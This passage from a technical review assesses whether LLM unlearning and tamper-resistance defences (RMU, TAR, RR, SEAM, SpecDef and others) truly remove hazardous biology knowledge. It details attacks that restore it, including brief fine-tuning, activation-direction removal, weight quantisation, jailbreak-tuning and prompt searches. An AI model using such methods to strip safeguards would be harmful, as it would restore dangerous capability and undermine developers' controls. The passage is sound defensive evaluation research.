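Far fewer than 1,000 examples were enough to restore most of the knowledge. Łucki and colleagues used ten examples from the retain set, which excludes the hazardous material by design, to raise accuracy to 61.6% for RMU, 57.0% for DPO and 52.7% for NPO. MMLU accuracy fell by less than two points. Ten passages of general text can't have taught Zephyr-7B hundreds of specialised facts.

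Unlearned models can also regain the ability to write answers. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, used gradient ascent and similar methods to unlearn hazardous knowledge in Zephyr-7B and the base version of Llama-3-8B. They then fine-tuned each model on paragraphs of general background related to 15 WMDP questions, after checking that the paragraphs didn't directly answer any test question. The models wrote answers to 70 questions, with no options to choose from, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10. For both models, fine-tuning raised the ratings from very low to close to their level before unlearning. In one set of tests on Zephyr-7B, the original model averaged 5.9, and the version unlearned with NPO averaged 1.0 before fine-tuning and 5.1 after it.

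Hu and colleagues suggest how retraining a model on text without the answer can bring the answer back. These unlearning methods make each word of a forbidden passage less likely, but they may leave the links between the words intact. To test this, the team trained Llama-2-7B to memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark". They then made the model unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair, and retrained it on text that ended at "Anthony". If the pair had appeared seven times in each original list, "Mark" came back every time after enough retraining. If it had appeared three times, "Mark" came back 23% of the time, and if only once, never. An attacker may therefore be able to recover a well-learned association by retraining the model on only the start of it.

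The evidence is less clear on how closely the attacker's text has to be related to the missing knowledge. In the name experiment, gibberish brought back the pair only 9% of the time, and a list of women's names 20%. Hu and colleagues conclude that related text works better. Yoon and colleagues question this after re-examining a later benchmark by several of the same researchers. Models in that benchmark had been trained for more steps on related texts than on unrelated ones, and most of the advantage disappeared when Yoon's team made the number of steps equal. With equal steps, the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum" worked about as well in the benchmark's Harry Potter test as passages about Harry Potter.

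### Recovery by rounding the weights

Sometimes no training is needed at all. People who run models on their own computers often save memory by quantising them, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this can undo unlearning. With N bits, a weight w becomes

Q(w) = Δ · round(w / Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

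and max|w| is the size of the largest weight in its group. Take a group whose largest weight is 200. (Real weights are much smaller, but only the proportions matter.) With four bits, Δ is 25, and with eight bits it is about 1.56. Suppose unlearning has moved a weight from 30 to 33. At four bits, both values round to 25, so the change vanishes. At eight bits, they become 29.7 and 32.8, and the change survives.

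Unlearning methods usually make small changes to the weights to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues tested models that had been fine-tuned on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels and had then unlearned part of that text. With methods that also tried to preserve general ability, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. Rounding the weights to four bits raised this to 83%, while rounding to eight bits made little difference. These models, too, had learned the facts late, by fine-tuning, so late learning alone doesn't guarantee that unlearning will last.

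The recovery of knowledge by rounding is about the clearest evidence that it was only hidden. Rounding uses only the unlearned weights, so by the data processing inequality, which RepNoise's developers used to justify their defence, the rounded weights can't contain more information about the text than the unlearned weights did. Any knowledge found in the rounded model was therefore still in the unlearned weights. Rounding is also a problem in ordinary use, because someone who only wants the model to fit on a laptop could restore the knowledge by accident.

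An obvious remedy is to change the weights by more than the rounding step, which later training methods also try to do. Zhang and colleagues tried larger updates to the parts of the network most involved in the unwanted text. This largely prevented recovery in several cases, but the results depended heavily on the settings, and in one case the model's score on a test of general factual questions fell to zero.

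### Probing Llama 3 checkpoints

Much of this evidence comes from Zephyr-7B, but informal tests from 2026 support the same conclusion for Llama 3. They covered six published checkpoints of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each unlearned with a different method. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP biology and the RMU version 28%. Removing a direction that separated the RMU model's activations from the original's raised its score to 53.9%. Fine-tuning the RMU model on GSM8K's school maths problems raised its WMDP score to 69.5%, while its MMLU score fell by about three points.

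One of the tests found no recovery at all. Its purpose was to see whether the unlearned models were simply refusing to use what they knew. Earlier research had found that a single direction in the activations largely controls refusal, and in one checkpoint, trained with a variant of RMU, removing that direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to zero. The biology score didn't improve, and the margin of error left room for a gain of at most 1.4 points. Fine-tuning on maths raised the same checkpoint's score by 24 points. So the knowledge was there, but whatever suppressed it was separate from refusal. (None of the other five checkpoints gave a clean version of this test.)

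Recovery also varied between methods. Maths training added only five points to the checkpoint that recovered least. Another checkpoint gained 28 points in biology, but its MMLU score also rose 30 points from chance, so the training had apparently repaired a broken model. School maths can't have taught it biology, but the gain doesn't show that the method had suppressed biology in particular.

### How sound is the inference?

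The argument depends on the facts being independent. Deeb and Roger could check this directly only for the random birthdays, using a model that had never seen them. The same check for pre-trained facts would require pre-training another Llama without them. For WMDP, they filtered out similar questions automatically and checked by hand that the closest remaining pairs concerned different facts. Some overlap could remain, but it would have to be extensive to explain a recovery rate of 88%. The results from maths problems, ten general passages and rounding depend much less on this assumption.

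Multiple-choice accuracy is good evidence that information survives but weaker evidence that an attacker can use it. Picking one of four options requires at most two bits of information, and a vague association may be enough. When Hu and colleagues attacked RMU, they easily restored its multiple-choice answers but couldn't get it to complete sentences. Łucki and colleagues found that their optimised strings could restore most of the accuracy without making the model able to hold a conversation. In the 2026 tests, removing a direction led models to answer more questions correctly, but in small samples of written answers, the reasoning was sound for only 40% to 47% of those questions. It was sound for only 60% to 63% of the questions that the unlearned models had answered correctly throughout, so lasting damage to the models was part of the problem.

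A low score after retraining would be harder to interpret than a high one. An earlier attempt to clear RMU's noise from Zephyr-7B removed a single direction throughout the network. This raised the model's score to 54.2%, about 70% of the way back to the original, and the remaining gap looked like knowledge that RMU had suppressed more deeply. Łucki and colleagues closed the gap by removing a separate direction at each layer.

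Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their method could also miss hidden knowledge. If each fact were hidden in a different part of the network, uncovering some facts might not uncover the rest. A defence that made fine-tuning fail would also produce a low recovery rate, even if the weights still contained the knowledge. They tested this with RepNoise and, after trying many settings, recovered as much as they did by fine-tuning the undefended model.

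Deeb and Roger's method also doesn't work for skills such as writing code, which can't be divided into independent pieces because practising one part helps with the others. They also point out that a model can be safe without having lost the information, if getting it out is hard enough, but this was usually easy with the unlearning methods tested here.

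## How do the defences compare under the same attacks?

Most of the defences failed when researchers ran the same attacks against many defended models. A little fine-tuning restored most of the suppressed ability in every model that still worked well as a general assistant. TAR held up better than the others, but it badly damages a model's general abilities even before an attack. Until these comparisons, developers had mostly chosen their own attacks and measures, so nobody could tell from the published figures which defence was stronger.

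### Eight unlearning methods and eleven attacks

Che and colleagues used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous biology: gradient difference, RMU, RMU combined with LAT, RepNoise, ELM, RR, TAR and PullBack & proJect (PB&J). PB&J searches for projections of the activations that degrade the model's performance as much as possible on the forget set and as little as possible on ordinary text. For every method, the team trained on the same 1,600 hazardous passages and up to 1,600 passages from Wikipedia. They saved eight checkpoints from each training run and added the public TAR-Bio-v2. The team included developers of ELM, RepNoise and LAT, so at least those methods were tested by people with reason to want them to do well.

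Five attacks work through the prompt. Three search automatically for strings of tokens, one has another language model propose the added text, and one uses a prompt written by hand. The six tampering attacks perturb the input embeddings, perturb the activations in an inner layer, prune weights, or fine-tune the model in one of three ways: LoRA on Wikipedia, LoRA on biology papers, and full fine-tuning on biology papers. Each attack had to use the same string, perturbation or retrained weights for every question, so it couldn't score well by forcing the right answer letter on each question separately.

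For each method, the table shows the checkpoint with the best unlearning score. The columns for prompts and tampering give WMDP biology accuracy after the most successful attack of each kind.

| Method | WMDP before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 7.8 | 0.00 |
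| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 52% | 1.3 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 59% | 6.8 | 0.84 |
| RMU + LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 60% | 7.1 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 59% | 7.1 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 59% | 7.6 | 0.95 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 61% | 7.6 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 54% | 1.2 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 63% | 7.8 | 0.85 |

Before any attack, the methods did better in Che's team's tests than in earlier tests on the same model. Gandikota's team had measured RMU at 46% and RepNoise at 60%, and Che's team got them down to 26% and 29% by tuning the settings. The poor earlier results therefore probably came from the settings, not from anything peculiar to Llama 3.

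The attacks reversed most of the better suppression. ELM rose from 24% back to 71%, the same score the undefended model reached after the tampering attack that worked best on it. RR regained 40 of the 44 points it had removed. Among the models that could still hold a conversation, RMU resisted the attacks best, but it still regained 31 of 44 points. Adding LAT to RMU didn't help. The combined model gained 32 points under attack and finished seven points higher than RMU alone. Sheshadri's team had found that adding LAT helped on Zephyr-7B, but the error margins were wide enough to make the benefit doubtful.

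### The unlearning score

To rank the methods, Che's team combined the loss of hazardous knowledge and the loss of general ability into one number. Let W be accuracy on WMDP biology and U general ability, for an original model M and an unlearned model M′:

score = ( [W(M) − W(M′)] − [U(M) − U(M′)] ) / ( W(M) − 0.25 )

U = ¼ MMLU + ¼ AGIEval + ½ (MT-Bench / 10)

AGIEval is another multiple-choice test. MT-Bench counts double because it is the only one of the three that requires the model to write. A score of 1 means that the model can only guess on hazardous biology questions and has lost no other ability, and the original model scores 0.

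For the original model, U is 0.64/4 + 0.41/4 + 0.78/2 = 0.6525. RMU has an AGIEval accuracy of 0.42, so its U is 0.59/4 + 0.42/4 + 0.68/2 = 0.5925, a loss of 0.06. RMU lowered WMDP accuracy by 0.44, so its score is (0.44 − 0.06) / 0.45 ≈ 0.84.

TAR lowered WMDP accuracy by nearly as much, 0.42. But its U is 0.54/4 + 0.31/4 + 0.12/2 = 0.2725, a loss of 0.38, so its score is (0.42 − 0.38) / 0.45 ≈ 0.09. Nearly all of the loss in U comes from MT-Bench. If U were a plain average of the two multiple-choice tests, TAR would score about 0.71. Its rank therefore depends heavily on the weight given to fluent writing, which should be large for a chat model.

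The formula doesn't take attacks into account. RR and ELM come first and second because they suppress the knowledge neatly in the model as released, but fine-tuning removes nearly all of that suppression in both. The score is useful to a company that serves a model through an API, where customers can't change the weights, but someone about to publish the weights should look at the tampering column first.

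### Recovery in sixteen steps, or one

Che and colleagues report that all their fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but an appendix lists four of the nine at 25 or 50 steps. Three of those four used 400 examples each of biology or hazardous text, and the other used Wikipedia. The limit of 16 steps may therefore not hold for every figure in the table. This discrepancy doesn't affect their most striking result, in which a single gradient step on 64 passages raised WMDP accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The passages came from ordinary biology papers in the retain set, so the result is further evidence that the methods had left the knowledge in place.

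Fine-tuning also took far less computation than searching for a prompt. By the team's count, GCG, the automated string search, needed 5,120 to 25,600 forward passes (runs of the model). The fine-tuning attacks needed 1 to 16, each with a matching backward pass to compute the gradients. The passes vary in length, so the comparison is rough.

### What tampering reveals about prompts

The ease of tampering matters even to companies that never publish their weights, because they need to know whether an untried prompt will get past their safeguards. They can't test every possible prompt, so Che's team asked whether tampering with the model could replace that testing.

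For 64 of the 65 unlearned models, the better of the LoRA and full fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks. The team then ran a harder test, using a prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Only team members affiliated with the institute knew how the attack worked. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. Evaluators can therefore use a short fine-tuning run as a fairly cautious estimate of what prompts could extract, but not as an upper limit, because the institute's attack recovered more on five models.

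Models that recovered more under milder tampering (perturbed activations, pruning or fine-tuning on Wikipedia) also tended to recover more under prompt attacks. A principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns behind many measurements, found three that accounted for 89% of the variation in success across all 11 attacks. Che and colleagues take this to mean that different attacks exploit related weaknesses.

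Some of that agreement may come from the sample, which included checkpoints from early in each method's training, before much unlearning had happened. A model still at 65% can't gain much under any attack, while one at 26% can gain a lot under all of them. The team gave less weight to poorly unlearned models, which reduces the problem but may not remove it. Tampering results on WMDP were also poor predictors of how much biology ability recovered on the institute's own questions, though pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia were partial exceptions.

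The team repeated the comparison on nine published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Eight had been trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ninth had been trained to comply with every request. Tampering broke the safeguards in all eight, including the RR, LAT and TAR checkpoints. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on every model except the ninth.

### Why TAR only reached 36%

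TAR's 36% seems to conflict with the independent re-tests, in which fine-tuning took TAR models above 60%. The most likely explanation is that Che's attacks were too short. The longest run listed is 50 steps, while Qi's group trained for 1,000. When Rosati, Zeng and colleagues attacked a TAR-defended Llama 3.1 model, most of their attacks needed about 65 to 125 steps on average to bring accuracy back above 60%, so a test that stopped at 50 could easily have missed the recovery. The LoRA results also fit this explanation, since both the TAR team and Qi's group broke TAR with LoRA, but none of Che's much shorter LoRA attacks did.

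The checkpoint may also have differed. Che's team had nine TAR models and does not say which one is in the table. The team trained eight of them itself, using 200 rounds against simulated attacks of 16 steps, whereas the original recipe used 750 rounds and 64 steps. If the 36% score came from one of those eight, the test attacks were about as long as the ones used in its training, which is the easiest case for TAR. The ninth was the public TAR-Bio-v2. It could well be the model in the table, because the accuracies listed there, 28% on WMDP and 54% on MMLU, are close to what Qi's group measured for it.

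The MT-Bench scores don't match, however. Che's team gives TAR 1.2 out of 10, while Qi's group gave TAR-Bio-v2 5.3 and the undefended model 6.8. Prompt formatting may explain the difference, since Qi's group found that one opening marker alone reduced the same checkpoint's programming score to zero. The difference affects the ranking, because with the 1.5-point loss that Qi's group measured, TAR's unlearning score would be about 0.66 instead of 0.09.

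Damage to the model could also explain part of the resistance. Qi's group traced some failed attacks on TAR to very large gradients in the first few steps, which ruined the attacker's copy of the model. A 16-step attack falls largely within that stretch, so some of Che's attacks may have failed for the same reason. We can't tell from the MMLU and MT-Bench scores, because they were measured before the attacks.

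There is also a smaller discrepancy: Che and colleagues say one of the nine fine-tuning attacks raised TAR's accuracy by more than ten points, but the largest rise in their table is eight. To settle these discrepancies, researchers would need to run a short and a long attack on one named checkpoint and measure general ability after each. For now, the 36% is good evidence that TAR survives a few dozen steps, but it can't support the claim by Tamirisa and colleagues that TAR withstands "hundreds of steps of fine-tuning".

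### Forty attempts per attack

*TamperBench* tests whether models keep refusing harmful requests, not whether they have lost hazardous knowledge. It was published in February 2026, and a revised version appeared later that year at KDD, a data-mining conference. Its 21 models include five published checkpoints of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with a different defence: RR, LAT, TAR, ReFAT or Triplet. ReFAT trains the model to refuse while a simulated attack deletes the activation direction that controls refusal. Triplet extends RR by also pulling the activations for different harmful prompts towards one another.

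Eight of the nine attacks fine-tune the model. Three train it on harmful answers, and one of these uses a French translation. Three more are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which adds a manipulative framing to the harmful training examples so that the model learns to comply with requests framed that way. The other two train it on harmless books, to imitate a user who removes a safeguard by accident. The ninth attack perturbs the input embeddings while the model runs.

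For each pair of model and fine-tuning attack, the team ran 40 trials with an automatic search over the training settings. It discarded trials in which MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by more than 10% and kept the most harmful of the rest. The limit excludes some attacks that destroy the model's general ability. In the first version, the most harmful ReFAT model under full fine-tuning had dropped from about 40% on MMLU-Pro to zero. The team didn't search over settings for the embedding attack, because each run took seven or eight times as much computation, so the benchmark may understate what that attack can do.

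Every model had a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12 compared with the undefended model, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy had fallen from 45% to about 18% before any tampering. Guessing gives roughly 10%. The other four defended checkpoints kept at least 40% accuracy.

TAR looks better on average than in the worst case. With a second grading model, TAR's score across the malicious attacks averaged 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. After these attacks, TAR still refused 38% of harmful requests, while the undefended model refused 10% and the other four defended models about 9% to 13%. The remaining refusals might frustrate an attacker who tried only one or two approaches.

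### How a leading defence lost its lead

The first version of *TamperBench*, for ICLR 2026, called Triplet "often the most robust and capability-preserving defense" in its abstract. Triplet lowered the average score across malicious attacks by 0.25 and hardly affected the MMLU-Pro score, but it lowered the worst-case score by only 0.01. In the KDD version the defences largely failed, including Triplet, which averaged 0.70 on the second grader against 0.76 for the undefended model.

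The KDD version used stronger attacks. The first version followed earlier papers, so its LoRA attack used 64 harmful examples, and its jailbreak-tuning data were 98% harmless. Mixing in harmless data makes sense when a company screens its customers' fine-tuning data, but someone who has downloaded the weights faces no screening. The KDD version used 1,350 examples per fine-tuning attack and made the jailbreak-tuning data entirely harmful. TAR's advantage in the worst case also shrank, from 0.21 to 0.12. The two versions may differ in other ways, and Triplet's averages come from different graders, so the stronger data may not account for the whole change. But in a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best LoRA results from about 0.63 to about 0.70, which suggests that the stronger data contributed.

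The limit on lost ability is inexact because the team measured MMLU-Pro on only 140 questions, which gives a standard error of about four percentage points at an accuracy of 45%. If the 10% limit means a tenth of the original accuracy, it allows a loss of 4.5 points, barely more than the standard error. Some trials will have passed or failed by chance. This hardly affects the main finding, because chance alone is very unlikely to have let through a highly harmful version of all 21 models.

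The team also built its own versions of several other defences, and its problems with two of them show how hard it is to compare defences fairly. CTRL rewrites training data into text that the model finds more predictable, and T-Vaccine trains the model to tolerate disturbances in selected layers. The team's versions of both cut Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU-Pro from about 40% to about 8%. The CTRL model kept repeating an answer from the examples in its prompt. But fine-tuning on the same data without CTRL's rewriting did just as much harm, so the data or training settings caused at least part of the problem. T-Vaccine's developers had measured usefulness only after further fine-tuning on a particular task, and may not have intended the model to work well before that.

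### Measuring the area under the curve

Che's team and the *TamperBench* team both report a model's state after an attack has finished. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, object that this ignores how long the safeguard lasted. A model that stays safe for 400 steps and then collapses is harder to attack than one that fails at step 50, even if they end up the same. TamperTest therefore fine-tunes each model for 500 steps on biology data and tests it every 100 steps. At each point t,

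S(t) = 1 − accuracy on WMDP biology

C(t) = average accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC

TRI = ∫ S(t) · C(t) dt

ARC is a set of science questions. TRI stands for tamper resistance integral, the area under the curve of S × C (safety times capability) during the attack. Because the two are multiplied at each point, a model scores high only when it is safe and capable at the same time. The published values run from 0.145 to 0.358, so the whole attack must count as one unit of time, which makes the TRI the average of S × C over the attack.

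Two hypothetical models both keep a capability of 0.6 while their safety falls from 0.75, the level of guessing, to 0.3. The first model's safety stays at 0.75 through step 400, so the product of safety and capability is 0.45 at the first five tests and 0.18 at the last. Joining the points with straight lines gives a TRI of 0.42. The second model's product falls to 0.18 by step 100 and stays there, which gives a TRI of 0.21, although the two models would score the same if tested only at the end.

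Suppose a third model is nearly useless, with a capability of 0.23 throughout, and gets 90% of the WMDP questions wrong. Its TRI is 0.9 × 0.23, or 0.21, the same as that of the good assistant whose safeguard fails almost at once.

Dahlgren and Muhamed tested 11 models, including the LAT, RR and TAR versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and TAR came last with a score of 0.145 (0.161 in the text). Its safety averaged 0.917, which means it answered only about 8% of the WMDP questions correctly, when guessing would get 25%. Its average capability was 14%, also lower than guessing should give. A model that scores this far below chance on both is probably failing to give readable answers, and TamperTest counts every unreadable answer on WMDP as safe. The result therefore can't settle the dispute over whether hazardous knowledge comes back in the TAR model.

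The same effect seems to have raised the scores of undefended models. Undefended Llama 3 8B models usually score about 70% on WMDP biology, which would limit the TRI to 0.30 even if their capability were perfect. Undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 0.316, so its measured accuracy on hazardous biology must have averaged less than 70% while it was training on biology. With a plausible capability of 0.65, its accuracy would have been about 51%. It may have become worse at answering test questions as it trained on raw text, which would raise its TRI just as a safeguard would.

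The differences between the Llama defences are too small to rank them confidently. LAT scored 0.321, only 0.005 more than the undefended model, and RR scored 0.297. Changing only the number of examples per training step changed the undefended model's TRI by 0.022. Each test also had only 100 questions, so the standard error was up to five percentage points. Dahlgren and Muhamed regard the rankings as stable. That may be true for models as far apart as the top and bottom of the list, but LAT's lead could easily be noise.

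An average over the whole attack also includes stages at which an attacker would not use the model, since a real attacker can save copies along the way and keep the best one. If hazardous knowledge peaks at step 200 and then fades because the training has begun to damage the model, the later decline raises the safety score even though the attacker can still use the copy from step 200. Testing every 100 steps would also miss the difference between a defence that fails after one step and one that fails after 90, and in Che's experiments most of the recovery happened in that range. The full curves, which Dahlgren and Muhamed also publish, are more informative than the area under them.

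### Are larger models harder to protect?

Larger models appear to be more dangerous after tampering, mainly because they give better answers. In the *TamperBench* comparison of sizes, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached a StrongREJECT score of 0.93 after tampering, against 0.83 for the 8B model. (The 0.83 can't be the 8B model's worst score in the full benchmark, which must have been above 0.86 if TAR lowered it by 0.12 and still exceeded 0.74.)

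Very small models can look resistant to tampering because their answers are weak. Qwen3-0.6B-Base, an Alibaba model with 0.6 billion weights, averaged 0.76 after malicious tampering, compared with 0.84 for the 8B model in the same family. The two refused about equally often, 12% and 10% of the time, but the smaller model's answers were vaguer and less convincing.

Dahlgren and Muhamed found no link between model size and TRI. Among the Qwen3 models, the 1.7B version scored 0.334, higher than the 0.6B (0.277) and 4B (0.284) versions. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B scored almost the same, at 0.320 and 0.316. These results are weak evidence for or against a link, because size affects the two parts of TRI in opposite ways. A larger model usually has more general knowledge, which raises C, and knows more about hazardous biology, which lowers S.

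The defended Llama checkpoints in all three comparisons have eight billion weights, and the 70B result covers only Meta's own refusal training. These results therefore don't show whether a defence such as RR or TAR would hold up better on a larger model.

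## Have newer training methods made suppression last?

The evidence so far suggests that newer training methods have not made suppression last much longer. Researchers published new defences in 2025 and 2026, but outsiders have tested few of them. Other teams have tried sharpness-aware unlearning and a method called SEAM on Llama 3.1 models, and neither protected them much better than older methods did. Spectral deformation and PATCHER did better in tests by their developers, whose papers describe how each can fail.

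### Flattening the loss around the released weights

After unlearning, a model's forget loss may be low at the released weights and shoot up as soon as the weights move. Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, looks for weights where a loss stays low across a whole neighbourhood. Researchers first used it to help networks cope with new data, and Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, applied it to unlearning. In simplified form, training minimises

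max L_forget(θ + δ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

where the maximum runs over every change δ to the weights with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ. This does for weights what latent adversarial training does for activations.

Suppose two sets of weights both have a forget loss of zero. A change of size δ raises the loss to 50δ² around the first set and to 0.5δ² around the second. If the radius ρ is 0.2, the worst losses nearby are 2 and 0.02, so SAM favours the second set. Ordinary training would favour neither, because both start with the same loss. But SAM's guarantee covers only changes up to size ρ, and an attacker can keep training until the weights are well outside that radius.

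Rosati and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by comparing the unlearning method NPO with a version that uses SAM. Both models started at about 28% on WMDP biology, and each was fine-tuned at five strengths, with three runs per strength. At the gentlest, the model without SAM reached 51% after 510 steps and the model with SAM reached 46%. At the other four strengths, accuracy passed 60% after an average of 40 to 66 steps without SAM and 43 to 73 steps with it. SAM delayed this by a few steps at three of these strengths and not at all at the fourth.

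There is also a theoretical reason to doubt it. Rosati's team points out that a flatter loss lets an attacker take larger steps without making training unstable. They don't rule out that a subtler way of reducing curvature would help, but their own method, described below, makes the loss steeper.

### Moving the weights further from the original

The best evidence on why suppressed knowledge returns comes from image classifiers. Training a control model that never learned the facts is impractical for Llama 3 but takes little compute for a small network. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained such controls using ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network, and CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 training images in ten classes.

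The forget set was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. The pictures had to be unusual because a network recognises a typical aeroplane whether or not it trained on that photograph. A network trained from scratch without the 500 pictures classified about half of them correctly. Several unlearning methods, including the circuit-breaker loss, reduced the original network's accuracy on them to roughly the same level.

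The team then trained each network further on the retain set alone, which contained none of the forgotten pictures. Accuracy on those pictures rose to nearly 100% for several of the unlearned networks but stayed at about 50% for the network that had never seen them. This suggests the unlearned networks still held information specific to those 500 images, because the extra training hadn't taught the networks to recognise odd aeroplanes in general. The result was similar when the forgotten pictures came from all ten classes.

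Siddiqui and colleagues next asked what distinguished the methods that resisted. The best predictor was the straight-line distance between the original weights and the unlearned ones. Methods that barely moved the weights were the easiest to reverse. A second test mixed the two sets of weights,

θ(m) = (1 − m) · θ_original + m · θ_unlearned

and measured accuracy as m went from 0 to 1. Between the original network and the one trained from scratch, accuracy collapsed partway along the line. It didn't collapse for the methods that were easily reversed, which suggests that an attacker could move back to the original network without meeting any obstacle.

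The team turned these observations into three defences. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and then retrains the network on the retain set. Weight Dist Reg rewards distance directly by minimising

L_retain(θ) − β · ‖θ − θ_original‖

where β sets the size of the reward. The third, CBFT, raises the loss halfway between the original weights and the new ones. The first two resisted relearning much better than the earlier methods, and CBFT was less effective. When the team instead applied TAR after an initial round of unlearning, it added no resistance.

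These methods lowered accuracy on new images, and the most resistant ones lowered it the most. The same trade-off may not exist in an 8B language model, and if it does, a developer may not find it acceptable. Rounding the weights restored much of the suppressed text in language models but restored nothing in these image networks, so the two settings already differ in at least one way.

Distance also can't be enough by itself. In many networks, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out moves the weights a long way without changing what the network computes. Distance predicted resistance among methods that mostly weren't designed to increase distance, but a method designed to do so could move the weights in a useless direction. Retraining on harmless data after adding noise seems less prone to this problem, because the noise destroys part of the network. Rosati's team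 is more sceptical about distance in large pre-trained models. They argue that such models start close to good weights for most tasks, and they cite earlier failed attempts to increase the distance by gradient ascent.

### Rebuilding from a fresh or damaged network

A more drastic remedy is to train another network to copy the unlearned model's behaviour, rather than keep the old weights. Lee and colleagues do this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) using distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the next-token probabilities of a teacher, here the unlearned model. The student starts either with random weights or as a deliberately damaged copy of the teacher.

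The argument for a fresh student again rests on the data processing inequality. Before training, the student's weights contain nothing about virology. Everything it learns about the teacher comes from the teacher's outputs, so it can't learn a fact that is in the teacher's weights but has no effect on those outputs. RMU or ELM would then only have to produce the right behaviour, which they do fairly well, and the student wouldn't inherit the hidden knowledge. This assumes that the training texts don't contain the facts and that the teacher's probabilities don't reveal them. A teacher that avoids a correct answer too consistently could still pass on information about it.

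The drawback is that training a fresh network to match an 8B model takes an amount of compute closer to pre-training than to the few hundred updates RMU needs. Starting from a damaged copy should take less, since part of the network still works, but some of the hidden knowledge may survive. More damage makes the unlearning more secure but requires more retraining.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) also replaces the old weights, but gradually, by repeatedly blending the current weights with freshly drawn random ones. If each blend were 90% current weights and 10% random ones, only about half a percent of the original weights' contribution would remain after 50 blends, apart from whatever training put back in between. With enough repetitions, the weights come to resemble those of an untrained network.

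The method's stated purpose is to slow relearning. It is designed to raise the condition number, the ratio between the largest and smallest amounts by which a matrix stretches its input. Training is slow when this ratio is high, because steps small enough for the steep directions make little progress in the shallow ones. According to the paper, the ratio is typically high in an untrained network and falls as the network learns. Overwriting weights should also destroy information, which would be more valuable than slowing relearning.

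### Making harmful training ruin the model

SEAM, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025, accepts that an attacker will fine-tune the model and tries to make the result worthless. It does this by setting harmful and harmless training against each other. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, give its main loss as

cosine similarity of g_harmful and g_harmless

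where each g is the gradient of the prediction loss on that kind of text. The loss is lowest, at −1, when the two gradients point in opposite directions.

In a model with two weights, the harmful gradient g_harmful might be (1, 2) and the harmless gradient g_harmless (2, 1), which gives a cosine similarity of 0.8. An attacker who takes a step of size 0.1 against the harmful gradient changes the harmless loss by about −0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 1) = −0.4, so the model gets better at ordinary text too. If SEAM has turned the harmless gradient to (−1, −2), the same step raises the harmless loss by about 0.5, so the model gets worse at ordinary text as it learns to give harmful answers.

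SEAM has two other terms. One raises the loss on harmful answers, using a logarithm to keep it from growing too quickly. The other trains the model on refusals, which SEAM's developers found kept it more stable than training on ordinary text.

The calculation holds only for small steps from the released weights. The loss does not ensure that the gradients still oppose each other after 50 steps. An attacker could also train on harmless text at the same time to keep the model useful.

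Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned several defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured how often each complied with harmful requests from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions and answers. After the attack, the undefended model complied 76.6% of the time and the SEAM model 73.4%. The rate was 50.4% for TAR and 56.8% for Vaccine, a 2024 method that trains a model to tolerate disturbed activations. The SEAM model evidently stayed coherent enough to comply, since a model wrecked by harmful training should produce gibberish, which a grader would be unlikely to count as harmful help.

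This result comes from a single outside test, and the version tested may not be SEAM at its best. In their main experiments, Kuo and colleagues trained SEAM on the dataset they used for TAR, to make the comparison fair. There, SEAM reduced the model's MMLU score much less than TAR did, from 68% with no defence to 63%, compared with 47% for TAR.

### Making every kind of fine-tuning unstable

Some attacks on TAR failed because the loss was so steep that the attacker's first steps overshot. Rosati and colleagues produce this condition on purpose with spectral deformation, or SpecDef. They start from a standard result about gradient descent. Let L be the smoothness constant, an upper limit on how sharply the loss curves. For a bowl-shaped loss, the best possible method that uses only gradients needs about

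√( 2L · ‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε )

steps to be sure of getting within ε of the lowest loss, where θ₀ is the starting point and θ* the attacker's goal. Multiplying L by 10,000 multiplies this number by 100. (The formula describes hard cases, so a particular attack may be faster.)

To increase L without changing the model's answers, SpecDef splits one layer into two that cancel out. A weight matrix W can be written as UΣVᵀ, where the entries of Σ, its singular values, say how much W stretches its input in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest few by a factor α, which gives Σ̃, and puts a compensating layer after the enlarged one:

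( UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ ) · ( UΣ̃Vᵀ ) = UΣVᵀ = W

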